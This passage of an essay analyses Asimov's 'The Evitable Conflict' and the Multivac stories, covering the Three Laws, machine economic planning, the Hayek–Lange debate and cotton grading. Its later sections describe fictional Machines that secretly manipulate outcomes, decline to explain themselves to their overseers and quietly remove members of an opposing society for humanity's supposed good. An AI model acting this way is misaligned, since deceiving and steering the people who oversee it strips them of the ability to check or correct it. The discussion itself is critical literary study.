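# Asimov's Machines and Multivac: Computers That Govern the Economy and Society

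## Asimov, his robot laws and the first giant computers

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was an American science fiction writer and biochemist who often wrote about a giant computer that runs human affairs for people's own good. In "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950 and set in 2052, four computers called the Machines plan the Earth's economy, one for each region. War and famine have ended, and people follow the Machines' directions because they think it wise to. In a loosely connected group of stories that began in 1955, a single government computer called Multivac runs society more directly. In one story it settles an American election after questioning one voter, and in another it forecasts crimes and answers the private questions of everyone on Earth.

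Such rule is usually called paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. The Machines and Multivac gained power through people's reliance on them rather than by conquest. People built them, fed them data and came to rely on their answers, mostly because those answers were better than their own. The stories leave open how far anyone can check such a ruler, and what people lose by having even a benevolent one.

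### Asimov, Campbell and *Astounding*

Asimov was born in Russia and came to the United States with his family in 1923. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, he discovered science fiction in the magazines his father sold in a candy store. In 1939 he published his first professional story and took his chemistry degree at Columbia University. He finished a doctorate in 1948 and joined the Boston University School of Medicine in 1949, so he was a young academic biochemist when he wrote "The Evitable Conflict". He left the post in 1958 to write full time, and for the next two decades he wrote mainly popular science and little fiction. Most of the well-known Multivac stories date from before this shift or soon after it. When he returned to giant computers in the 1970s, he could look back on some twenty years of real computing.

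Most of the early robot stories appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction*, a monthly that began in 1930 as a pulp, a cheap magazine of adventure fiction, and led the American field through the 1940s. John W. Campbell, a physics graduate who had been a popular science fiction writer, edited it from late 1937 until his death in 1971. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr*, he supplied his writers with ideas, but by 1950 he had begun to restrict them more than he stimulated them.

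The magazine's lead was also slipping by then. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Astounding Science-Fiction*, the first rivals to challenge it successfully were *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, which arrived in 1949, and *Galaxy*, which arrived in 1950. In May 1950, one issue before "The Evitable Conflict", Campbell printed L. Ron Hubbard's first article on Dianetics, the pseudoscience that later became Scientology. Asimov placed the main Multivac stories with other magazines.

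Later in 1950 the small publisher Gnome Press brought out *I, Robot*, in which Asimov put nine robot stories into chronological order and joined them with new linking passages. In these passages a reporter interviews Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, as she retires, and each story is one of her memories. The book begins with Robbie, a nursemaid robot of 1996 that cannot speak, and ends with "The Evitable Conflict". Calvin treats the Machines as the end of the line of development that began with Robbie. "The Machines are robots, and they are running the world," she tells the reporter just before the final chapter. Magazine readers in June 1950 had met the story as a puzzle about small errors in an economic plan, but in the book it became the outcome of half a century of robots, told by a narrator who openly prefers them to people.

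### The Three Laws and the positronic brain

Asimov, in *Robot Dreams*, a collection of 1986, recalled that he had pictured robots from the start as products of careful engineering, with safeguards inside them. He called the safeguards the Three Laws of Robotics. In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and may not let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
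3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or the Second Law.

"Runaround" (*Astounding*, March 1942) sets out all three laws, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates their introduction to "Liar!" (*Astounding*, May 1941). It is uncertain who thought of them, since Asimov and Campbell each credited the other.

Gregory Powell, one of two field engineers in "Runaround", gives an example of how the laws are ranked. A robot that knows it is walking into danger turns back, as the Third Law requires. If a person orders it to go on, the Second Law overrides the Third, and it continues despite the danger.

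Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, roughly like a voltage, and the strongest potential determines what the robot does. Normally a higher-ranked law produces a stronger potential, but circumstances can change this, as they do in "Runaround". On Mercury, Powell's partner sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, but gives the order casually, so the Second Law potential is weak. Because Speedy is a very expensive model, the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. Gas near the selenium pool corrodes iron, and at a certain distance from the pool the two potentials cancel out, so Speedy circles there for hours, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into sunlight that would kill him within minutes. The First Law then overrides the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

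Asimov located the Laws in the positronic brain, an invented device that he described as a spongy globe of platinum-iridium about as big as a human brain. Physicists had discovered the positron only a few years before he began the series, and he chose "positronic" because it sounded more exciting than "electronic", though he meant nothing essentially different by it. He admitted that the energies involved would in all likelihood make such a brain impossible forever. The plots depend on the rule that nobody can build one without the Laws. A robot therefore behaves well because of how it is built, and its owners need not rely on its promises or its upbringing.

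Asimov's Laws leave the meaning of their words open. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the Laws a matter of jurisprudence more than of science, and notes that Asimov got many stories out of probing their loopholes as a lawyer would. *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov* (Blaha, 2019) observes that most of the stories center on a conflict between two of the Laws, and that many of these conflicts arise because later robots interpret "harm" in more sophisticated ways. "The Evitable Conflict" takes this tendency furthest, since the Machines have to decide what harms a world economy, a much less definite question than whether a man is about to die of heat.

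### Susan Calvin and Stephen Byerley

Two characters voice nearly all the opinions about computer rule in "The Evitable Conflict", and both have a history that affects how far to trust those opinions. Susan Calvin, born in 1982 in the book's chronology, is the "robopsychologist" of U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, the company with a monopoly on positronic robots. She explains robot behaviour by working out what the Laws require. She is cold in manner and usually right, and she says she likes robots considerably better than human beings.

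Stephen Byerley is the World Co-ordinator, the head of the world government, and he may be a robot. The doubt begins in "Evidence" (*Astounding*, September 1946), in which Byerley, a district attorney, runs for mayor of an American city. A rival politician, Francis Quinn, spreads the charge that nobody has ever seen him eat, drink or sleep. Calvin hands Byerley an apple and he eats it, but she points out that a good enough imitation would include a stomach. Byerley refuses dissection or an X-ray on grounds of privacy, so only his conduct can be tested. Breaking one of the Laws would prove him human, but keeping all three would not prove him a robot. He may "simply be a very good man", because decent people also protect others, respect proper authority and look after themselves.

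Byerley settles the election when he punches a heckler who has dared him to, in front of a huge crowd. Calvin announces that Byerley is human. She later tells him privately that a robot could strike a man without breaking the First Law only if the man were another robot. Years later she tells the reporter that she thinks Byerley was a robot, but this cannot be proved because he had his body atomized when he decided to die.

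In the same private talk, Calvin makes the claim that prepares the way for the Machines. She says that if a robot could be built to serve as a civil executive, it would be the best one possible. The Laws would make it incapable of harming people or of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. Although it could live for ever, it would leave office after a decent term, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. Byerley objects that it might fail because a positronic brain is less complex than a human one. Calvin replies that the robot would have advisers, as human rulers do.

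The First Law's ban on harming people might well rule out cruelty, but it is hard to see how it rules out stupidity, which is the subject of Byerley's objection to Calvin's argument. Calvin's ideal ruler also deceives its subjects from beginning to end, which she counts as kindness. Governing usually means hurting some people to spare others, and the First Law makes no provision for that. "Evidence" raises this difficulty itself. Alfred Lanning, Calvin's senior colleague, doubts that a robot could be a prosecutor, since prosecutors send people to prison or to death and the First Law protects the guilty as fully as the innocent. Calvin answers with the example of a madman about to set fire to a house full of people. A robot would stop him, and would kill him if there were no other way, although the conflict might then drive the robot mad. She argues that Byerley, as a prosecutor who exposes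 dangerous men, protects "the greater number" and so satisfies the First Law at its strongest.

Lanning reads the First Law as a guarantee to each person, while Calvin reads it as requiring robots to weigh the total harm across many people. In "The Evitable Conflict" she extends this reasoning to humanity as a whole, which justifies most of what the Machines do. By then Byerley has been Regional Co-ordinator and, since 2044, the first World Co-ordinator. He comes to Calvin because he is worried about the Machines, and if she is right that he is a robot, he is bound by the same Laws as they are.

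### Computers around 1950 and the name Multivac

Few readers of "The Evitable Conflict" had seen a computer. They were most likely to have heard of ENIAC, which the United States Army had paid for and which newspapers in 1946 called a giant brain. It filled a large room, and only a trained staff could set it up for a problem. Its designers, John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, went on to build UNIVAC, which the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC* calls arguably the first computer to become a household name. They had proposed it to the U.S. Census Bureau in 1946 as a machine for tabulating statistics, and it passed the Bureau's tests in 1951, a year after Asimov's story came out. It contained more than 6,000 vacuum tubes (glass valves later replaced by transistors), weighed over seven tonnes and cost about a million dollars. Customers, including private companies, acquired 46 of them within six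 years. The public still pictured a computer as a government machine, especially after the television network CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the 1952 presidential election.

Asimov had been writing about such machines without calling them computers. He had imagined robots too large to move, which could only think and report their thoughts. One, a talking museum exhibit, appears in "Robbie", his first robot story. Later he called them "brains", as in "Escape!" (*Astounding*, August 1945), where a machine named The Brain designs a starship. "I didn't think to call them computers," Asimov said in 1986, adding that computers entered his fiction only after real ones existed and the public knew of them. "The Evitable Conflict" combines the language of robots and computers. Byerley describes the Machines as a vast mass of "calculating circuits", but insists in the same sentence that they are still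 robots within the meaning of the First Law.

Asimov based the name Multivac on a misunderstanding of UNIVAC, which stands for Universal Automatic Computer. He explained in his autobiography that he had taken it to mean "uni-vac", a machine with one vacuum tube, so he named his own, much larger computer for its many tubes. In "The Last Question" he gave a different derivation, in which the final "ac" stands for "analog computer".

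The mistake fits a wider assumption that more computing power always means a bigger machine. Asimov wrote that he could imagine a more powerful computer only as one with more and more tubes, and that he grasped miniaturization only once it had started. This may explain some of the politics of the stories as well as their machinery. Under that assumption, the most powerful computer is a public work on the scale of a dam. A country has one, the government owns it, and everybody has to bring their questions to it.

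### The stories and how far they agree

These are the stories that matter most for the subject, with what the computer does in each:

- "The Evitable Conflict", *Astounding Science-Fiction*, June 1950: four Machines plan the world economy.
- "Franchise", *If*, August 1955: Multivac questions one American voter and works out the election results from the answers.
- "The Last Question", *Science Fiction Quarterly*, November 1956: Multivac and its successors try, over trillions of years, to find out how to stop the universe from running down.
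- "Jokester", *Infinity Science Fiction*, December 1956: Multivac investigates where jokes come from, at the request of one of the few people with a gift for asking it good questions.
- "All the Troubles of the World", *Super-Science Fiction*, April 1958: Multivac forecasts crimes and advises people on their private problems.
- "The Machine That Won the War", *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, October 1961: Multivac gets the credit for directing Earth's victory in an interstellar war.
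- "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, May 1974: the rule of the Machines is over, and the characters look back on it.
- "The Life and Times of Multivac", *The New York Times Magazine*, 5 January 1975: Multivac looks after what is left of the human race.

The robot stories share a rough chronology, which Asimov tightened for *I, Robot* and extended much later, adding a Zeroth Law that ranks humanity above any individual. The Multivac stories have no such chronology. In "Franchise" the computer handles American elections and is, as far as the public knows, half a mile long and three storeys high. In "All the Troubles of the World" it fills Washington, D.C., and serves the whole planet. Asimov reused the name whenever a plot needed a very large computer, so a power Multivac has in one story may not exist in another.

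Calvin says that the Machines are positronic robots, so they have the Three Laws. Multivac is a mass of vacuum tubes, so the rule that nobody can build a positronic brain without the Laws doesn't cover it. Blaha lists "The Life and Times of Multivac" among the robot stories, but that classification doesn't show that Multivac has the Laws. Unless a story states that Multivac is under the First Law, a reader can attribute its good intentions only to what that story says about its purpose, its programming or the people who run it.

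## How the Machines plan the world economy

Most of what readers learn about the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" comes from the regional Vice-Co-ordinators, who each explain some part of the planning while playing down a mistake. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is falling short and a food plant at Tientsin, in northern China, has laid men off. None of this is serious in itself, but such errors are supposed to be impossible, so Byerley tours the four regions to ask about them.

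### From data to advice

The planning starts with data that people collect and feed in, such as farm weather, labour supply and the popularity of foods. Hiram Mackenzie of the Northern Region, the only one of the four regional heads with any training in robotics, says that people and ordinary mechanical devices both screen the figures for mistakes. The Machine then compares each item with everything else it has received over the years and rejects what doesn't fit. It cannot make up for figures that nobody supplied. Lincoln Ngoma of the Tropic Region recalls a labour shortage at a place in Mexico with too few women living nearby, and says nobody had thought of giving the Machine "sexual data".

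Ching Hso-lin, who heads the Eastern Region, says that deciding where to put factories is one of the Machine's chief tasks. If an area has too few plants, transport makes up too much of the cost of its goods. If it has too many, they run below capacity or harm one another by competing. The Machine looks for the arrangement between these extremes. It also forecasts how much of each product people will buy and how many workers will be available for a project, given the needs of other projects.

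To plan the East's food supply, the Machine has to foresee changes in taste early enough for the necessary materials and power to be ready. The East relies on huge plants that grow food in vats, mainly yeast flavoured to pass for steak, milk or iced fruit. The plants grow more than 2,000 strains and add new ones every month. The yeast's basic diet is nitrates, phosphates, traces of metals such as boron, and sugar from broken-down wood. But growers have bred the strains for taste, and some can no longer live on that diet. One needs the vitamin biotin, and others need seventeen different amino acids. A fashion for one flavour therefore raises demand for particular chemicals, and the industry as a whole depends on timber, power and steel. When Tientsin shuts down several vats, the workers who do not want other jobs go to a new plant at Colombo, in Ceylon.

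Managers receive the Machine's answers as directions that they are free to ignore. Ngoma says that people in the Tropics feed the Machine data and follow its directions. He insists that the region could manage without it, though more slowly and perhaps less well. Ching calls his own post largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Officials hardly check whether managers comply. Madame Szegeczowska, the European Vice-Co-ordinator, suspects that the company running the mercury mine never consulted the Machine, but she has only the directors' word that they did. Byerley sees a danger in managers being able to ignore the Machines, which cannot enforce their answers.

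### Four regions and four Machines

Each region has its own Machine and its own place in the world economy.

| Region and capital | Main territory | Population (millions) | Area (million sq. miles) | Economic position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern (Shanghai) | China, India, Burma, Indochina, Indonesia | 1,700 | 7.5 | Crowded; expanding fast on vat-grown food |
| Tropic (Capital City, in Nigeria) | Most of Africa and Latin America, Arabia, Iran | 500 | 22 | Newly opened land, rich in minerals and short of labour |
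| European (Geneva) | Europe without Britain and Russia, the Mediterranean coasts, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay | 300 | 4 | Shrinking population; dependent on the North |
| Northern (Ottawa) | The United States, Canada, the former Soviet Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand | 800 | 18 | Still dominant, but losing ground to the others |

The regional populations add up to 3.3 billion, the figure Asimov gives for the Earth. Just over half live in the East, at about 227 people per square mile, ten times the density of the Tropics. This helps explain why the East farms yeast while the Tropics have work for every immigrant.

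The regions have replaced nations, and the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in 1950, now share a government and a Machine. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, connects this arrangement with the founding in 1945 of the United Nations, the first international body whose resolutions could legally bind most of the world's states. The arrangement also suited Asimov's preference for large political units. As Reger recounts, Asimov wrote in a 1987 editorial that somebody was bound to govern him, "either a distant bureaucrat, or the neighborhood bully", and that he would vote for the bureaucrat.

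Trade and ownership cross the regional borders. The mercury mine in Spain, for example, belongs to a Northern company. Each Machine therefore has to take the work of the other three into account. Calvin points out that each Machine's calculations assume the others are perfect, so a fault in any one of them spoils the answers of all. If the Northern Machine overestimated next year's steel, the Eastern Machine would plan new vats around steel that would never arrive, and the Tropic Machine would plan for food from those vats.

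Byerley has found imperfect results in all four regions. According to Calvin, this does not help locate the source of the trouble, because one faulty Machine would look much the same from outside as four. People also cannot use one Machine to check another, since each one's calculations are based on the others being right.

### The end of "inevitable" wars

Byerley uses a short history of Europe's wars to explain why such small errors frighten him. He says every period has had a question that only force seemed able to settle. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, people fought over whether the Hapsburgs or the French royal houses would rule the continent, and whether it would be Catholic or Protestant. Later they fought over which European powers would control the resources of the rest of the world. People called each conflict inevitable, but war resolved none of them. They faded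 when society changed. The French Revolution brought down the dynasties, industry and nationalism pushed religion aside, and the colonies decided they could do without their rulers.

The central dispute of the twentieth century was whether economies should follow Adam Smith, with private owners trading in markets, or Karl Marx, with common ownership and a plan. Atomic weapons made it too dangerous to wait for this dispute to fade as earlier ones had. Robots and space travel then made it obsolete. Byerley says that neither doctrine fitted the new conditions and that both "ended in almost the same place".

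He argues that people fought over who should own factories and mines because the owner decides how to use them. Once a Machine can work out the best use and everyone follows its answer, the owner has nothing left to decide, so a steelworks would produce the same steel whether a man, a nation or all mankind owned it.

This addresses only half of what ownership means, because an owner also collects the profits. Asimov's characters behave as if ownership still matters. Companies have directors, an iodine plant goes bankrupt, and Szegeczowska is pleased that Spaniards are buying the mercury mine, because advertising her region's dependence on the North is humiliating.

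Calvin tells Byerley that his observations are not very profound. If each settled quarrel has given rise to a new one, as he observes, the worldwide robot economy should produce one too. Byerley does not want that conclusion, though he admits it may be true. He expects the Machines to be an exception and to end this cycle of wars and every later one, provided that they do their job. The dispute over whether to obey them already looks like the next quarrel in the series.

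### A design that nobody can check

Byerley first asked for an inspection of the Machines, but Vincent Silver, director of research at U.S. Robots, told him that no human could carry one out. A team of mathematicians had spent several years calculating a positronic brain that could do similar calculations itself. They used this brain to calculate a more complicated one, then used that one to calculate the next. The Machines are the result of ten such steps.

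People could presumably check the first brain against the mathematicians' own work. After that, their confidence in each brain depends on their confidence in the one that helped design it. Even if each step had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the designers' intentions, the chance for all ten steps together would be only about 90 per cent. Silver sees no such risk, saying that the Machines correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. But he cannot demonstrate this, and Calvin, who built her career on explaining robots, remarks that roboticists can no longer understand their own creations.

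Byerley and Silver then secretly gave a Machine the original data for the steel decision, its own answer and a record of what had happened since, and asked it to explain. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought that either the Machine lacked the data for a definite answer, which he considered unlikely, or the First Law prevented it from answering because the data implied that the Machine could harm a human being.

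Officials can check the Machines' plans only by their results. An engineer who can't follow a calculation can still test a bridge by driving a lorry over it. An economic plan is harder to test this way, because it should be compared with the best possible plan, which only the Machines can work out. Officials can see that steel is piling up, but they can't tell whether any plan would have avoided it.

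### The waste figures

The story comes closest to testing the Machines' planning in Byerley's interview with Ching. Ching defines waste as defective supply or defective demand, and says it came to less than a tenth of one per cent of the region's total turnover in the past year. Byerley answers that it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent in the Machine's first years, so the share wasted has risen by up to a hundredfold. Ching defends the increase by saying that the East has used the Machine to expand its yeast industry twentyfold within a decade, and that more complicated work brings more imperfections.

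Size alone cannot explain the change, because both figures are already shares of turnover. If the East once turned over 100 million units of goods a year, a thousandth of one per cent was 1,000 units. Twenty times the turnover with the same share of waste would mean 20,000 units. A tenth of one per cent would mean two million, or 2,000 times the original amount. (This assumes that the whole economy grew as fast as yeast did. It probably grew more slowly, which would make the total smaller but leave the hundredfold rise in the share as it is.)

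Ching's argument therefore requires planning to become less accurate as the industry grows. If the share of waste rises in proportion to the industry's size, twentyfold growth takes it to 0.02 per cent, a fifth of Ching's ceiling. If it rises with the number of ways in which products can affect one another, it could reach 0.4 per cent, because twenty times as many products make about 400 times as many pairs. The story's upper figure lies between these two results, so complexity might account for it, but only if difficulties increase much faster than output.

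The timing of the waste weakens Ching's explanation more than the amount does. Growing complexity should have increased waste gradually over the ten years, but the errors that worry Byerley are recent. The canal was on schedule six months ago, the mine has been failing since last spring and the vats closed in the last few months. Yearly waste figures would have largely settled the matter, but Byerley and Ching compare only the beginning and end of the decade. Ching himself doesn't seem wholly satisfied. He interrupts his defence to bring up the bankrupt iodine plant, which puzzles him because the Machine approved a more efficient rival in the same city and never warned the bankrupt plant's manager to modernize.

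### The 57-degree July

Byerley also suspects that somebody is feeding the Machines false figures, but Mackenzie tells him this is practically impossible. Mackenzie says a wrong datum is one that conflicts with all the other known data, and that people have no better test of error than the Machine has. If it were told to plan farming in Iowa for an average July temperature of 57°F (14°C), it would give no answer. It could do the calculation, but it would reject the figure because years of other data put the probability of such a July at almost zero.

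To deceive a Machine, a person would have to invent a set of falsehoods that agree with one another. The falsehoods would also have to be too subtle for the Machine to detect, or fall outside its experience. Mackenzie thinks the first requirement is beyond human ability. He thinks the other is nearly so, and that it gets harder to meet every second as the Machine's experience grows.

This would work well against misprints and clumsy fraud, but it tests whether figures agree, not whether they are true. After a great volcanic eruption, a cold July might be real, and the Machine would be most likely to reject the correct reading in the year when farmers needed a new plan. The Machine could also accept false figures. If every factory in an industry has always understated its capacity to get an easier target, the reports agree with one another and pass.

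Mackenzie's test also fits poorly with what Calvin says about the four Machines. If each Machine assumes the others are perfect, it accepts a small, plausible error from another Machine without the scrutiny it gives the Iowa temperature.

### What the cotton buyers know

Mackenzie rules out false data and blames the errors on data that nobody has. Mackenzie's example is the cotton buyer, who pulls a tuft from a bale, looks at it, teases it out, listens to it crackle and touches it with the tongue. The buyer then assigns the cotton to one of about a dozen classes, which mills use to decide what to pay and how to blend it. The Machine cannot yet replace buyers because nobody has measured how much each of the properties they judge matters. Textile chemists can guess at some of these properties, such as the length and slickness of the threads, but there may be several dozen. The buyers cannot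 explain their judgments and say only that anyone can see which class the cotton belongs to.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave a general account of such skills a dozen years later in *Tacit Knowing*. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote, and his first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist coordinates a complicated set of movements without being able to list them, and may even be quite wrong about how it works. Polanyi argued that people attend to the whole while relying on the parts. If they turn their full attention to the parts, the performance breaks down.

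Polanyi found the same structure in recognizing things. A doctor learns to identify a disease, and a zoologist an insect, through long practice under a teacher, not from a textbook. His closest parallel to the cotton buyer is the doctor who taps a patient's chest. The tapping itself takes delicate skill, and the doctor judges the result by touch and hearing together. Polanyi allowed that later study can identify some of the clues an expert uses. He doubted that a list of them would replace the expert, because a clue looks different in isolation and the learner still has to discover the knack of combining them.

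Instruments have since largely replaced people in real cotton grading. According to Delhom, Knowlton and colleagues (2020), in *The Classification of Cotton*, the United States Department of Agriculture grades essentially the whole American crop. Its human classers once judged the length of the fibres, their colour and the amount of leaf left in them. Instruments took over length in 1991, colour in 2000 and leaf in 2011. The Agricultural Marketing Service's *Revision of Cotton Classification Procedures for Determining Cotton Leaf Grade* (2012) wrote the leaf change into the rules. Instrument readings of colour had been available since 1991, but the Agricultural Marketing Service explained in 2000 that the industry had asked the department to keep human graders for the official colour grade until confidence in the readings grew.

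The instruments scan a small comb of fibres for length, clamp it and pull until it breaks to measure its strength, and blow air through a plug of cotton to gauge how fine and mature it is. These were new measurements, not ones drawn from classers' explanations of their skill. Mackenzie's "not yet" was therefore a sensible qualification, and his belief that people would still have to discover new kinds of data also holds up well. A human classer still examines every sample for bark, oil, plastic and other foreign matter.

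However, the cotton buyers' inability to explain how they judge cotton does not account for the errors. They were just as unable to explain it ten years earlier, when waste in the East was perhaps a hundredth of what it is now. Missing knowledge of this kind would keep a plan from ever being perfect, but it doesn't explain why the plan would get worse.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already described a much larger gap in what planners can know. He argued that the facts about people's wants and society's resources exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of separate people. If one mind had all these facts, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic.

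Many of these fragments concern particular circumstances of time and place. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Unlike the cotton buyers, such people can often put what they know into words. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost when turned into statistics. To produce a figure for the centre, an official has to lump together goods that differ in quality and location, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

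Someone on the spot also needs news from elsewhere, and Hayek thought that prices supply it. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. People all over the world then use less tin or turn to substitutes, and most of them never learn why the price rose. He compared prices to a telecommunications system in which each producer watches a few dials. A Machine doing the same job would need someone to report the loss, as well as current figures on every use of tin, on its substitutes, and on the substitutes for those.

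Mackenzie therefore concedes far less than Hayek asks. Mackenzie treats the unknown as a list of special skills that research can shorten, while Hayek thinks new unknowns appear every day, because in his view economic problems arise only when something changes. Hayek also warned economists about the word "datum", which means something given, and asked to whom all these facts are supposed to be given. Mackenzie's account of wrong data begins after the figures have come in, so it does not address that question.

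AIER, an American free-market institute, has applied this argument to Asimov's Machines. It points out that a person who pays two dollars for a bottle of water on a hot day reveals that the water is worth at least two dollars to them, and that this information did not exist before the sale. AIER argues that the Machines could learn from past sales, but that once they directed all exchange, they would get no new evidence of what people want. That conclusion is too strong for the economy in the story, where the Machines could keep learning because consumers still follow food fads, firms still compete and managers may disobey. It is still fair to doubt whether they would learn enough, and soon enough.

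### The planners' reply

The best-known answer from the other side is "The Computer and the Market", an essay by the Polish economist Oskar Lange published in 1967, two years after his death. Thirty years earlier, Lange had tried to show that a socialist state could set prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when demand fell short. He was replying to Hayek and others, who had said that no planner could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. In the later essay, Lange argued that this objection no longer held because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as an old and poor calculating device, because it works slowly, goes through booms and slumps before reaching an answer, and makes some people richer and others poorer in the process.

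Lange's claims for the computer were even more modest than Byerley's. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and he wanted to keep the existing market in consumer goods, where actual sales would confirm or correct the computed forecasts. He thought the computer was indispensable for planning long-term investment. Prices are a poor guide there because they reflect present conditions, and nobody demands television sets, for example, before there is a television industry. Ching's yeast plants, which introduce new flavours every month, pose that kind of problem, and it is the strongest case for having something like a Machine.

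Lange's reply deals with the difficulty of calculation, and faster computers have helped planners with that. It does much less to answer Hayek, who in 1945 granted that the calculation could be done and asked where planners would get the figures. Keeping a market for consumer goods is a partial answer because customers can still show what they want by what they buy, but planners would still not know what a shipper knows about this week's empty steamers.

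### Prices, rival aims and the meaning of "best"

The officials in Asimov's story mention costs, wages and overheads, and the cotton buyers help to fix prices, so the world of 2052 still uses money. Asimov never explains whether the Machines set prices or only read them. If they only read them, they depend on the markets they are supposed to have improved on. Machines that set prices would need another way to find out how scarce things are and how badly people want them. Hayek argued that even a single all-knowing planner would have to give each resource a number for its relative importance, so the Machines would need something like prices in their own calculations.

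Those numbers depend on whose wants count, and for how much. The story's one measure of success, waste, does not account for this. Ching defines waste as a mismatch between supply and demand, and many quite different plans could bring it close to zero. One plan might finish the Mexican Canal first, while another might build up industry in Europe. The workers who go from Tientsin to Colombo do not count as waste, however hard the move is on them. Byerley says the economy runs in the best interests of humanity, but the regions want different things. Szegeczowska asks what is best for Europe and answers drily that it is to be an economic appendage of the North.

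Lange wrote that a planner must begin by choosing something to maximize, such as the growth of national income over a certain period. Nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" mentions having made such a choice. The First Law doesn't settle it, because it forbids harm but gives no way to rank two benefits. AIER lists some of the decisions that programmers would face, such as whether to value every life equally or to give more weight to the young and productive. It adds that politicians would keep interfering with the program to protect their friends, much as they protect steelmakers with tariffs. That danger seems smaller for Machines whose workings no human can follow, but their obscurity also makes a bad initial choice much harder to correct. By the end of the story, Calvin believes that only the Machines know what is good for humanity. If she is right, neither the Co-ordinator nor the engineers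 could recognize a mistake about it.

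## How the Machines remove their opponents

Byerley finds no fault in the Machines or their data on his tour, and the errors in steel, mercury, food and canal-building are still unexplained. But he has noticed that several of them involved members of the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and engineers who oppose the Machines. He thinks these members are sabotaging the economy, while Calvin concludes from the same evidence that the Machines are removing them.

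### The members and their losses

The Society grew out of the Fundamentalists, the anti-robot movement that organized the hostile crowd at Byerley's election speech in "Evidence". Its members say that the Machines destroy initiative and rob people of their souls. Ngoma considers them crackpots, "but harmless", and Mackenzie thinks they would once have opposed mathematics or writing. Byerley takes them more seriously because, though few, they run factories and farming combines. They hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy".

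| Who | What went wrong | What they lost | Tie to the Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rama Vrasayana, head of an iodine plant in the East | A more efficient rival opened in the same city, and the Machine gave him no warning | His plant; he now works for the rival as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility | Member |
| Francisco Villafranca, engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal | Part of the works caved in | His post; he refused a junior one and left | Member who attended its yearly conference in New York |
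| Consolidated Cinnabar, Northern owner of the Almaden mercury mine | Output has been falling since the spring | The mine, which it is selling to a group of Spaniards | At least one of the men concerned is a member |
| The directors of World Steel | The company made 20,000 long tons too much | Their grip on the industry, which Calvin says they are losing "or will" | Five directors are members |

These memberships don't prove as much as Byerley thinks. If one senior industrialist in ten belonged to the Society, a board of ten directors would include at least one member about two times in three, so the link with Consolidated Cinnabar means little. The five members on the board of World Steel are harder to explain by chance. So is the membership of both Vrasayana and Villafranca, since two men picked at random would both belong only one time in a hundred.

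But Byerley chose the cases himself. He tells Calvin there are more mishaps of the same sort, and he never says how many involved no member of the Society. Nobody connects the layoffs at Tientsin, one of the four problems he started with, to the Society, and Calvin never explains them.

### Byerley's plan for a ban

Byerley argues that no group can seize more power at everyone else's expense while the Machines rule, so anyone who wants to do that needs the public to lose faith in them. He suspects the North most. The East and the Tropics are too busy growing within their own borders to attempt conquest, and Europe has no military strength. The North is still the strongest region but is losing ground, and most of the Society's members come from there. He thinks its members deliberately ignore the Machines' answers and accept the losses because they hope to gain from the confusion after people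 abandon the Machines.

Byerley wants to outlaw the Society for Humanity and remove its members from every responsible post. Applicants for executive and technical jobs would have to sign an oath that they did not belong to it. He admits this means "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties", but he expects the Congress to agree. In "Evidence", he refused an X-ray on principle and promised to defend other people's rights once he was elected.

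Calvin tells Byerley that his plan to ban the Society for Humanity won't work, and predicts that he will meet trouble at every turn if he tries it. She implies that the Machines would obstruct a ban even while they are removing the Society's members, but she doesn't explain why. A ban would end the career of every member, including those who have done no damage, and the Machines can apparently get the same protection by moving a few people into lesser jobs.

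### Calvin's argument by elimination

Calvin agrees with Byerley that the Machines calculate correctly and receive correct data. Byerley's theory is that the economy is going wrong because some managers don't carry out the Machines' answers. Calvin replies that the Machines allow for disobedience in advance, so it makes no difference to the result. "Nothing is wrong!" she tells him. In her view, the Machines intended the surplus, the bankruptcy and the delay.

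Calvin takes the first premise on trust from Silver, who cannot inspect the circuits, and the second from Mackenzie, whose test catches only figures that disagree with one another. She also omits a possibility that Mackenzie describes at length, that a Machine can calculate correctly from true figures and still go wrong because nobody gave it a figure it needed, as happened when planners in Mexico overlooked the shortage of women. But missing figures should cause scattered errors, not errors that repeatedly harm members of one society. Calvin's conclusion therefore depends as much on the pattern of membership as on ruling out other explanations, and she accepts the pattern from Byerley without checking it.

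### Correcting for disobedience

Calvin supplies the third premise herself. She says that whenever an executive departs from the Machine's directions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine calculates how far and in which direction that executive tends to stray, then adjusts its advice just enough to cancel the tendency.

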